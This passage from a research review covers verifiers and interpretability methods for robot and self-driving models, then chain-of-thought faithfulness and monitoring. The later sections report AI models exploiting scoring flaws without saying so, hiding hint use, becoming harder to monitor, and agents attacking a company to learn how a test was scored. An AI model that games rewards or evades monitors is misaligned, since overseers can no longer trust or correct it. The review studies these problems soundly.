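Having more candidates did not help by itself. Choosing among them at random gave 77.5% in the HDH simulation and 44.1% in the DIVER simulation, close to the results without a verifier.

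Some of these gains are more certain than others. HDH's 3.5-point gain in simulation has a standard error of about 2.3 points if the 600 episodes per method are independent, so it could be chance. The evidence from the real arm is stronger. In 50 trials per task and method, successes at putting a soft toy on a plate rose from 32 to 47. Successes at taking a cube out of a drawer and closing the drawer rose from 19 to 26, which was not statistically significant. In DIVER's real-world test, the robot succeeded in 56 of 96 trials without a verifier, 63 with a verifier that weighted all moments equally, and 69 with DIVER. The difference between the two verifiers is only six trials, so it is weak evidence that DIVER's unequal weighting helps.

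A robot can use only verifiers that are fast enough. At 15 commands a second, eight movements last about half a second. When Hsieh and colleagues used GPT-6 as the verifier in simulation, each decision took a median of 7.4 seconds, including network delays, compared with 0.7 seconds for HDH. GPT-6's average success rate was no higher than HDH's.

*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) describes a method that avoids the delay by running a large model only at the start. A vision-language model draws a path for the gripper from the first camera image. Then, at each step, a written formula scores five candidates by how closely they follow the path, which takes less than a millisecond. Success rates rose by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real robots. These are probably percentage points, because Zhang and Shah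 elsewhere describe a rise from 31.3% to 59.2% as 27.9%.

In this case, a person can see the standard the verifier applies, which is a path in an image. If the path leads to the wrong cup, anyone looking at the image can see the mistake before the arm moves. But the path doesn't change if the cup moves, and because the image is flat, two movements at different distances from the camera can get the same score.

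### Choosing the best candidate is not rejecting a bad one

None of these three systems rejects every candidate action. If HDH gives its two candidates success probabilities of 0.10 and 0.12, the robot carries out the second, even though either would probably fail. Zhang and Shah acknowledge that their verifier can only pick from what the VLA proposes. In simulation, their gains levelled off beyond eight candidates. In the RoboCasa tests, the older π0 never succeeded at navigation tasks, even with DIVER or any of the four other selection methods.

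To catch a bad output, a verifier also needs a threshold score below which the robot stops or asks for help. The success rates in the table don't show how well HDH or DIVER would catch bad outputs this way. A verifier can rank candidates correctly even if all its scores are far too high, but with a fixed threshold, such scores would let bad movements through.

### How written and learned checks compare

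Written checks cover few kinds of failure but can cover those thoroughly. Wan and colleagues describe a check for a robot arm working next to a person, which researchers tested in simulation with recorded human movements. It allows a movement only if the arm could stop completely before the person could come within its range. The check applies to any task and any object the arm might be carrying, but it can't detect that the arm is about to pick up the wrong cup. A learned verifier might detect the wrong cup but may miss a danger that doesn't affect the task. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks that score safety separately from success, robots that complete more tasks are not safer.

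A checker in a car must raise very few false alarms. If it examines two trajectories a second, it makes 7,200 decisions an hour. Wrongly rejecting one good trajectory in 10,000 would make the car brake for no reason about every 83 minutes. Written checks cause false alarms when they rely on worst-case assumptions, such as that a person might lunge towards a robot arm at any moment. Engineers can see which assumption is responsible and decide whether to relax it.

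Developers can use data to set a learned verifier's false alarm rate. One method collects the failure scores of successful runs and sets the alarm threshold above 95% of them. About 5% of later successful runs should then trigger an alarm, but only if those runs resemble the earlier ones. The method doesn't limit the rate of missed failures, because a failure that resembles a success gets a low failure score and doesn't trigger an alarm.

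Errors that the checker shares with the system it checks are harder to measure. HDH receives image features from the VLA it judges, and DIVER uses only the VLA's internal representation of each candidate. If the VLA's features don't distinguish a full glass from an empty one, neither verifier can tell them apart.

A model can even check its own outputs. In *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample 16 movements from a VLA, convert each into tokens with a version of FAST, and use the same VLA to calculate how probable each movement is. This raised success on familiar real-world tasks by an average of 17.1 points, so a checker can be useful even if it shares errors with the model it checks. A random sample can be a clumsy version of what the model usually does, and the model's own probabilities can reveal this. But the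 score measures how much a movement resembles the human demonstrations, not whether it will succeed. If the model mistakes a bowl for the cup, it will propose reaching for the bowl and also assign that movement a high probability.

A written check can also share errors with the system it checks, as when the stopping-distance check received its distance from the car's own perception. Certified Control removes most of this dependence, though a faulty lidar would still give bad data to both the main system and the monitor.

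Trusting a written check requires different evidence from trusting a learned one. For a written check, engineers can prove that the code follows the rule, then measure the few quantities it assumes, such as the braking rate on a wet road. The proof no longer applies if a network replaces part of the rule. Wan and colleagues describe a safety filter whose mathematical guarantee holds for an exact function. Its designers trained a network to approximate that function, but did not verify in their experiments that the network met the conditions of the proof.

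A learned verifier must be tested on many failures. To show that it misses fewer than one failure in 1,000, engineers would have to see it catch about 3,000 in a row, by the same 3/*n* rule as for crash-free miles. The real-world HDH verifier learned from only 120 attempts, some of which were successes.

The results of even a large test can become outdated. Wan and colleagues point out that the evidence for learned verifiers comes from candidates that nobody had optimised to get past them. If engineers later train the robot to get high scores from its verifier, it will tend to find movements that the verifier wrongly approves. The old miss rate will then no longer apply, and the engineers will have to measure it again with failures from the retrained robot.

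## Can people recover what a learned representation means?

The verifiers HDH and DIVER evaluate a robot's movements from a VLA's internal vectors, but they output only a score, which doesn't show what the vectors represent. Other researchers try to interpret such vectors directly, mostly with methods borrowed from work on language models.

### Reading a vector and testing the reading

A probe is a small model that predicts a property people have defined, such as whether a gripper is closed, from a network's internal vector. Researchers record the vectors for many inputs, label each input, and train the probe to match the labels. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results.

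Suppose a robot's network holds the vector (3, 5). The first number tracks the distance to a cup and the second tracks the brightness of the room. The next layer computes

speed = 2 × first number + 0 × second number.

A probe can read the brightness perfectly from the second number, but the robot moves at speed 6 whether the room is bright or dark. An earlier layer computes the brightness, and nothing after it uses the result. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but not that it affects the output.

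Researchers intervene to find out whether the network uses the information. They change part of the vector, let the rest of the network run, and compare the outputs. The speed stays at 6 if they set the second number to 0, but drops to 0 if they set the first number to 0. Thompson followed the same logic when clamping circuit cells.

Probes have another limitation, which is that somebody has to think of the label first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for structure without labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each vector *v* as a sum

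*v* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector, the *d*s are learned directions, called features, and the *f*s are their strengths, most of which are zero. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used SAEs with four or eight times as many features as the vector has components, and let only 64 be active at a time. People then name a feature based on when it is active. Grant and colleagues chose names partly by using a score, calculated by multiplying how much more active a feature is in tasks that involve a concept by how often it is active overall.

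An SAE can reproduce a vector closely and still lose information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues averaged over the 50 action tokens that the VLA π0.5 processes at once, then applied an SAE. The reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variation in the averaged vectors, but feeding it back into the model cut success on LIBERO from 89.9% to 3.3%. The averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. In the original OpenVLA, which outputs movements as bins, inserting an SAE at any layer but the last reduced success to zero, because small errors pushed the output into the wrong bins.

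### Turning up "fast"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a way to label parts of a VLA without training an SAE. Much of a transformer consists of feed-forward layers, whose output is a sum

*a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + …

Training fixes the vectors *w*, while their strengths, the *a*s, depend on the input. The model's last layer can convert any vector with the same number of entries as a *w* into scores for the tokens in its vocabulary. Häon and colleagues applied that layer to each *w* separately and read the highest-scoring tokens. If those tokens include "fast", "quick" and "rapid", the vector gets the label "fast".

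Training on robot data did not destroy such patterns, even though a VLA outputs only action tokens. Häon and colleagues sampled ten vectors from each layer of π0-FAST and of the vision-language model it started from. They counted a vector as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 tokens had something in common, and found similar shares of interpretable vectors in both models. Action tokens appeared among the top tokens at every layer, most often at the last.

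To test whether the labels were related to movement, the researchers picked groups of 10 or 20 "fast" vectors and fixed their strengths at a high value while OpenVLA carried out ten long tasks from LIBERO. They did the same with "slow" vectors. Averaged across all settings, the gripper moved 27.73% further with the "fast" group than with the "slow" one, and in some settings up to 148.54% further. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect ranged from almost nothing to large relative to the ordinary variation between runs.

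They also amplified "up" vectors in different parts of the model. The gripper's average vertical displacement was 0.098 when they changed all layers, 0.086 when they changed only late layers and 0.007 when they changed only early layers. The difference between all layers and early layers was only about a third of a standard deviation, so it would often not be visible in a single run.

These experiments show that the vectors can change a robot's speed, but not that OpenVLA normally controls speed this way, since the intervention forced the strengths to values that might never arise on their own. Comparing "fast" with "slow" also doesn't show how either differs from no intervention. Häon and colleagues designed a stricter test for a real UR5 arm, which carried a toy penguin at different heights and a toy seal at different speeds. They compared their chosen vectors with no intervention, with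 words such as "low" added to the instruction, and with randomly chosen vectors. The random vectors were needed to separate the effect of choosing vectors by their label from the effect of disturbing the network at all.

### Does the robot go to the cup or to the place where the cup was?

In most robot training data, each object sits in roughly the same spot in every demonstration of a task. A feature that is active whenever the robot reaches for the soup could therefore represent either the soup or a position on the table. Steering the feature won't show which one it represents, because the arm goes to the same spot either way.

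Grant and colleagues tried to determine whether a VLA's internal vectors stand for a goal or a path by replacing a large part of the model's computation. They recorded the vectors during a successful run of one task, then copied them, step by step, into a run of a different task in a different scene. The robot should look for the cup in the new scene if the vectors stand for a goal such as "pick up the cup", and repeat the old movement if they stand for a path. The study included more than 420,000 runs across five VLAs with 450 million to 7 billion parameters and ACT, a smaller robot model that takes no instructions.

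At each step, the researchers measured whether the new movement was closer in direction to the movement from the recorded task or to the one the robot would normally make. With π0.5, it was closer to the recorded task's movement 99.6% of the time over 1,968 episodes. The figure was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, not far from the 50% expected if neither direction were favored. All five VLAs mostly failed at their instructed tasks.

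The figure for π0.5 is less surprising given where Grant and colleagues intervened. They overwrote the vectors for all 50 action tokens at layers 16 and 17, apparently the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. Very little computation remains after those layers, so the copied vectors may have fixed the movement almost directly, leaving the new scene little chance to change it. Even a network that represented "the cup" in its early layers could give the same result.

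Tests without copying are better evidence that the robot depends on positions. Grant and colleagues describe a VLA that puts a can of soup in a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres, it dropped the soup off the table. They also cite a benchmark in which OpenVLA and π0 failed every LIBERO task after objects had moved slightly, while π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. Another study they cite found that π0 associates objects' names with their positions in the demonstrations.

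Grant and colleagues repeated the copying experiment on a real UR10e arm. The arm switched to the injected task in 26 of 26 trials with the task set up in one orientation, and in 18 of 26 with it set up in another. It never switched when they injected nothing or a random direction. They then moved the object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm closed its gripper at the object's old position, either on empty air or on a different block.

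The study also contains a clear case of information that a network holds but hardly uses. Probes could easily recover the instruction from the internal vectors of the VLAs. To see whether the instruction mattered, Grant and colleagues deleted it:

| Model | LIBERO group | With instruction | Without instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 92.4% | 58.0% |
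| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 98.8% | 12.0% |

In the Object group, the scene nearly always shows what to do, so the robot barely needs the instruction. In the Goal group, the same scene allows several tasks, and the robot usually fails without an instruction. Four of the five VLAs gave the instruction less weight than the image whenever the scene showed the goal. A probe would have detected the instruction in every group.

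With π0.5, they also showed where the instruction takes effect. They ran the model without an instruction and copied vectors from a run with one into only the vision-language part of the network. Success in the Goal group rose from 6% to 80%. The same kind of copying failed in OpenVLA-OFT, where success in the Object group fell from 96.0% without the instruction to 14.6% after the copying. The intervention seems to have damaged a computation that was working, so a drop in performance after an intervention doesn't by itself show that the network needed the original values.

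### Putting the concepts inside the planner

All these methods try to interpret a network after training. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional instead changed the network so that part of it has to work with named concepts. *Nature* published their work on this Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) on 2 September 2026. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, described an earlier version.

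Motional's test car is modular up to a point. Perception software gives the planner a list of objects, and the planner is a network trained on 80 hours of expert human driving. It works in four steps:

1. One part turns the scene into a vector.
2. Another part proposes a set of candidate trajectories.
3. A third part combines the scene with each candidate *i* to give a vector *zᵢ*.
4. The last layer, *R*, turns each *zᵢ* into a single score for how human the trajectory looks. The car follows the one with the highest score.

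CW-Net removes *R* and puts two parts in its place. A classifier *C* turns *zᵢ* into values for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and a new last layer *R*′ computes the score from those values alone:

score = *R*′(*C*(*zᵢ*)).

Engineers leave the rest of the planner unchanged. They train *C* to match human labels for each scene and *R*′ to pick the same trajectories as the original planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million scenes, each with several labels.

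As a simplified example, suppose there are only two concepts and *R*′ computes 2 × "approaching stopped vehicle" + 1 × "close to cyclist". A plan to stop has values of 0.8 and 0.1, so it scores 1.7. A plan to continue has values of 0.3 and 0.1, so it scores 0.7, and the car stops. If the first value for the stopping plan had been 0.2, it would have scored 0.5 and the car would have continued. The concept values therefore determine what the car does, whereas a probe's reading has no effect on the system's output.

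In the example, the same scene has a different value for "approaching stopped vehicle" under each plan, because *zᵢ* combines the scene with the plan. A high value means that the scene and plan together resemble training examples with that label, not necessarily that there is a stopped vehicle ahead.

In simulations on nuPlan, every driving measure stayed within 1% of the original planner's after the change, and Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, gives the same figure for the published version. But planners with similar average scores can still behave differently in rare situations. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced nuPlan's current form, acknowledges that its scores reward conservative driving, so a planner that brakes too readily may lose few points.

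### Parked cars, a cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues then tested CW-Net in a real car on closed ground, with a safety driver who could see the concept values on a screen.

The car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver manually moved the car further from them, the value dropped and the car drove on. This test used a variant of CW-Net in which the classifier ran alongside the planner and did not feed into it. The concept value was therefore a probe reading, and the evidence linking the stop to the parked cars came from the driver's experiment. That evidence isn't conclusive, because moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else.

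Elsewhere the car always stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, even though no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone and ruled it out as the cause, because the car still stopped at the same place and the concept rose and fell in almost the same way.

In the third test, the car stopped for a cyclist every time. A later analysis found that a separate rule-based safety system had stopped it, while the planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit him. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. Anyone watching the car would have concluded that the planner had taken him into account, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

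A low value alone could not have established this, because it would have been just as low if the planner had reacted to the cyclist in a way the classifier failed to label. The reading was still reason enough for the driver to be careful and for the engineers to investigate.

### Do the explanations help people?

In an online study for the preprint, Kenny and colleagues showed 120 people the events from the three road tests. Half saw CW-Net's explanation and half saw a generic one, and all then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first idea. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a large difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. However, a false explanation that contradicted the driver might also have lowered agreement.

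The published version includes studies that ask people to predict what the car will do, which is a better test. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports two of them. One had nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and the other had 99 participants and compared concepts with information about speed and steering. Predictions improved in both, including for surprising events in the larger study. However, a person drove the car for the road recordings in the larger study, and no study has tested whether the explanations prevent crashes.

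### Can a wrong concept be a faithful explanation?

The classifier often mislabels road scenes. In the 2024 preprint, its average precision was 23% and its recall 77%. At those rates, if a concept applied to 100 scenes, the classifier would flag 77 of them, along with about 258 scenes to which it didn't apply. The Rundown reports that the validation results for the published version still show errors.

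Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful because the car acts only on the concepts. By this standard, the phantom vehicle beside the cone is a good explanation, since a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle" did lead the planner to stop. An engineer who wants to fix the planner needs to know that, especially because the vehicle wasn't there. But the explanation is faithful only as a statement about the planner, and a passenger who reads it as a report about the road will believe something false.

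The claim of faithfulness also has limits within the planner. The concepts determine which candidate trajectory is selected, but another part has already chosen the candidates, so the concepts can't explain why there wasn't a better one among them. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why a concept is active either. And as the cyclist example showed, the concepts leave out anything that overrules the planner.

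A more serious problem is that the number behind a label may contain information that the label doesn't describe. Suppose a classifier gives 0.90 for "close to cyclist" when the cyclist is on the right and 0.95 when she is on the left. Both values fit the label, since she is close in both cases. But the last layer can learn to use the difference to choose the correct side to pass her on. Someone reading the two high percentages would not know that the difference between them indicates which side she is on.

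Researchers call this leakage and have studied it in concept bottleneck models, the family of networks that CW-Net's design comes from. Such a model might first predict "striped" and "black" from a picture, then use those predictions to name the animal. These models are appealing because a person can correct their concept predictions. If the model has missed the stripes, an expert can set "striped" to 1, and the answer should improve.

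Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that this can fail when the picture is unlike the training data. The leaked information is then unreliable, and it still affects the answer after the expert corrects the concepts. Their model, MixCEM, allows leakage for the sake of accuracy but tries to limit the harm by learning to use leaked information only when the picture resembles the training data.

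Leakage might help explain why CW-Net matches the original planner so closely when its labels are so often wrong. If *R*′ received only the labels, more of the planner's decisions would probably change. The close match could also occur without leakage, because *R*′ only has to rank the candidates in the same order as the original planner, and a classifier that makes the same mistake for every candidate may not change that order. Engineers could test for leakage by rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 before *R*′ receives it. If the driving got much worse, the exact values had been carrying information that isn't in the labels.

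### Concepts without names

Human labels can express only what people already have words for. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so it may represent ideas that no player has named. McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained probes on AlphaZero to detect familiar concepts, such as which side has the more valuable pieces. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts unfamiliar to human players.

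They took positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another and compared the network's internal vectors along both lines. Then they looked for a direction *v*, with as few non-zero components as possible, along which the vectors from the better line scored higher than those from the worse line. Such a direction might reflect a plan or be an accident, so they applied two filters. They kept a direction only if it captured something common in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They also trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that scored high on the direction, and kept the direction only if the weaker version then chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind.

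In the last stage, four top grandmasters first solved some of these positions on their own, then studied others along with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried new ones. All four did better at the end. The group was small, and some of the improvement could come from getting used to this sort of puzzle or to AlphaZero's general style.

The researchers had a vector and a set of examples, but no definition to give the grandmasters. The players could comment on what the positions had in common, but the researchers tested whether they found the moves. A person can apparently learn to use part of a learned representation before anyone can say what it means, much as a student picks up a teacher's judgment from examples.

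### Networks that describe other networks

Labeling directions one at a time takes a lot of work, so researchers have begun to train language models to describe internal representations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave a language model, the describer, internal vectors from another model along with a question about them, and trained it to answer in words. Part of the training needed no human labels, because the describer only had to predict the text around the point where the vectors came from. In one test, the other model had learned a word it was not supposed to reveal. The describer could often name the word from the vectors, even though it appeared nowhere in the text.

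An answer in fluent English is easy to read but may not come from the vectors. If the vectors come from a sentence about Paris and somebody asks which country the model is processing, a describer that recognises the city can answer "France" from its own general knowledge, even if the other model never represented the country. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 and found that describers could do well on common tests without access to the other model's internal vectors. High scores on those tests therefore did not show that a describer had read anything from the vectors. The secret word is a better test because the describer could not guess it from the text.

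Researchers can also train another network to rebuild the original vector from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must contain most of the information in the vector. But if the two networks train together, they may settle on a private code, a form of leakage in which some phrases carry meanings an ordinary reader would never take from them. Even a perfect description covers only what the vector contains, so researchers still need interventions to find out which parts of it the network uses.

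### A translator that says what people expect

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a deeper problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, published in December 2021. In their example, a diamond is kept in a vault with a camera. One network, the predictor, receives the camera's images and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Engineers want to know whether the diamond is safe, so they train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal vectors.

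If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, a person who looks at the images still sees a diamond. The predictor may well represent the theft, since predicting later images requires tracking what happens to objects.

The reporter is trained on cases where people are sure of the answer. It could fit these cases either by translating what the predictor represents about the diamond or by working out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both methods give the same answer in every training example, so they get the same training score. Their answers differ only when the thief uses the picture, because the predictor then represents the diamond as gone while a person watching the video would believe it is safe.

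It isn't obvious whether training would produce a translator, which connects the predictor's representation to human words, or a model that imitates human judgment. Translating may become harder as the predictor gets more complex and less like human thought, while imitating human judgment may stay about as hard as before. But if the predictor has something close to a single number for "diamond present", reading that number is far simpler than simulating a person.

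Christiano, Cotra and Xu went through a series of remedies and looked for a way in which each could fail:

- Engineers could give the people who label the examples more time, better instruments and AI assistance. The reporter might then simulate these better-informed people, and would still be wrong wherever they are.
- They could penalise reporters that need a lot of computation, in the hope that simulating a person is expensive. For a very complex predictor, though, honest translation might be more expensive still.
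- They could ask many related questions and penalise contradictions. But a simulated person with consistent beliefs gives consistent answers, including false ones.

The Alignment Research Center wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so it rejected a proposal if it found a single plausible way for it to fail. In early 2022 it offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 main prizes, but none of them solved the problem. Someone who only wants a method that usually works could reasonably accept a lower standard.

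Experiments show some of the same failures. In 2022 Burns and colleagues trained a probe without any human labels. Training pushed its probabilities for a statement and its negation to add up to one, and the smaller of the two towards zero, which ruled out a probe that always answers 0.5. They expected a representation of truth to meet both requirements. A year later Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that many other features meet them too. When a text mentioned what a character named Alice thought, the probe could end up tracking Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

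Other results are more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the question and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They trained probes only on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. On a standard measure of how well a score separates true statements from false ones, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the model's answers for Alice and its answers for Bob. When Bob's questions were also harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75%.

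These models still contained the correct answer internally when their output was wrong, and a simple probe could find it. But Mallen and colleagues had created the errors themselves, by fine-tuning models that could already answer the questions. They also knew the right answers, so they could tell when a probe had failed. In the vault case, nobody would have an answer to check the reporter's against.

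## Does written reasoning make a learned system readable?

Mallen and colleagues had to train a probe to find the correct answer inside their models. Many recent language models also write a chain of thought before answering, which people can read without a probe.

The words in a chain of thought have their ordinary meanings, which the model learned from human writing, so a reader can understand "the customer paid 75 dollars, so the refund should be 75". Engineers defined the "amount" field in the refund request and wrote the software that acts on it, but they wrote no rule connecting that sentence to the refund. The network computes each new token from everything before it, including the original request, and its weights determine how much the sentence matters. The network might have issued the same refund after a quite different sentence.

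### Does the answer depend on the text?

Suppose a model is asked to calculate 17 × 24 + 9 and writes "17 × 24 = 408", then "408 + 9 = 417". It may have used the written 408 to compute 417, or it may have computed 417 directly from the question without using the written steps. The text is the same either way. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes this distinction for robots, between actions generated through the written reasoning and actions generated alongside it.

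Suppose a model writes 408 as an intermediate value and then answers 417. To test whether the answer relies on the written reasoning, researchers can change the 408 to 418 and let the model continue. If it does, the answer should become 427. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which one intermediate value in a task is changed and a separate program calculates what the answer should now be. Because some models give a different answer after any edit, the test includes a placebo condition that changes the task without changing its meaning. An unchanged answer is still hard to interpret when the edit introduces an error. A model that still answers 417 may have ignored the text, or it may have read the 418 and corrected it.

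A transformer with 60 layers can carry out at most 60 steps that depend on each other before it outputs the next token. The result from its last layer can return to the first layer only as a token, so a longer chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The text may still not be readable, since tokens can carry information without having their usual meaning. But readers have reason to expect the text to show more of the reasoning for a hard problem than for an easy one.

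### Tests with hints

The best-known measurements come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to A when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint as a reason.

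"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" reports how often models mentioned a hint in their written reasoning when they had used it to answer a question. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In another experiment, researchers trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

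These tests mostly use hints that the model can follow without written reasoning. Choosing A because a professor prefers it, for example, takes no calculation. In August 2025, Von Arx and Deng of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. The chains of thought almost always showed that the models had used the hint.

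The type of hint also matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Anthropic's figure for the same model was 39%, so none of these three results can be treated as DeepSeek-R1's overall faithfulness.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. A model might write, "The professor suggests A, but let me check", and then choose A for reasons that don't mention the professor. Judges could disagree about whether this is an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that results are sensitive to the classifier that makes this decision. Results can also depend on whether people read the model's reasoning or the answer it then gives the user, since *Why Models Know But Don't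 Say* (2026) finds that the two can diverge.

### The case for reading it anyway

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should monitor a model's written reasoning despite its flaws. Hard tasks force a model to use the text as working memory, and models trained on human writing tend to write down their intentions even when they don't have to. Monitoring also doesn't require a complete explanation. If an agent writes that it plans to delete a customer's files, the monitor, whether a person or another model, can stop it without knowing every cause of the plan.

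The argument depends on how developers build and train their models. If a grader rewards chains of thought that look harmless, training may change the text without changing the behaviour. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had observed this in experiments earlier that year. Long training that rewards only correct answers could also make the text less like ordinary language, and new architectures could remove the need for text. Korbak and colleagues therefore called the opportunity fragile and asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote their paper.

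Records of written reasoning can also help explain an incident afterward. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought to infer that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

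This doesn't mean that Astra behaves worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It escaped detection mostly in tests that instructed it to, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. But if a monitor relies on the chain of thought, fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when the chain of thought reveals less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading the chain of thought.

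The overview does not state whether the automated graders in Astra's reinforcement learning could see its chain of thought. If they couldn't, the decrease must have a cause other than those graders scoring the text directly.

### Alpamayo, a car that writes its reasons

Some driving models also write text before they act. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and then outputs a trajectory for about the next six seconds. An explanation might read, "Slow down and stop, because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk."

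The explanation has no direct connection to the wheels. A separate network, the action expert, turns random numbers into 64 pairs of numbers by flow matching, as in the robot model π0. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature for a tenth of a second, and written equations of motion convert the pairs into points on the road. Suppose the car is moving at 10 metres per second and the next pair is −2 m/s² and 0.02 per metre. A tenth of a second later, it will have moved 0.99 metres, slowed to 9.8 metres per second and turned by about 1.1 degrees. (The curvature is the same quantity, 1/*r*, that the 2016 NVIDIA car used.)

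The trajectory is therefore easy to read, and so is the explanation. The open question is how they are related, because the action expert receives the model's internal vectors for both:

trajectory = *D*(images and motion, explanation).

Like a planner that receives both a list of objects and an embedding, *D* may follow the explanation or give it little weight.

Alpamayo's training data includes 700,000 video segments that NVIDIA labelled with explanations it calls chains of causation. For each segment, a human annotator or a model such as GPT-5 looked for possible causes in the first two seconds of video, then used the next six seconds to identify what the driver did, so that the explanation couldn't cite events that hadn't happened yet. Labellers had to choose the decision from a fixed list, such as "yield" or "lane change", and include only causes that bore on it. These rules exclude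 vague remarks about sunny weather, but the labellers still had to infer the driver's reasons as outside observers. Alpamayo therefore learned to write what an observer would consider a good reason for the driving in the video, which is not necessarily what caused its own output.

### How NVIDIA trained the two to agree

After this first stage, the explanation and the trajectory often contradicted each other. The NVIDIA team added reinforcement learning with a reward for agreement, which a written program calculates:

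1. It converts the trajectory into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left".
2. It extracts the intended manoeuvre from the explanation.
3. It gives a reward of 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if it can't interpret the explanation.

Another model scored the quality of the explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the one in the training data. The results for a version with 0.5 billion parameters were:

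| Training | Quality of explanation | Agreement | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Plus reward for quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Plus rewards for quality and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Plus rewards for quality, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

When training rewarded only the quality of the explanations, the explanations improved, but the trajectories matched them less often. Someone who judged the system by its explanations would have thought that every part of it had improved.

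An explanation can score 0.85 for agreement with the trajectory and still have no influence on it. If both respond to a red light in the image, they will agree without one affecting the other. Training can also raise the score by changing the explanation to fit the trajectory. The program compares only manoeuvres, so "slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the red light" earn the same reward when the car brakes, even if only one is the reason.

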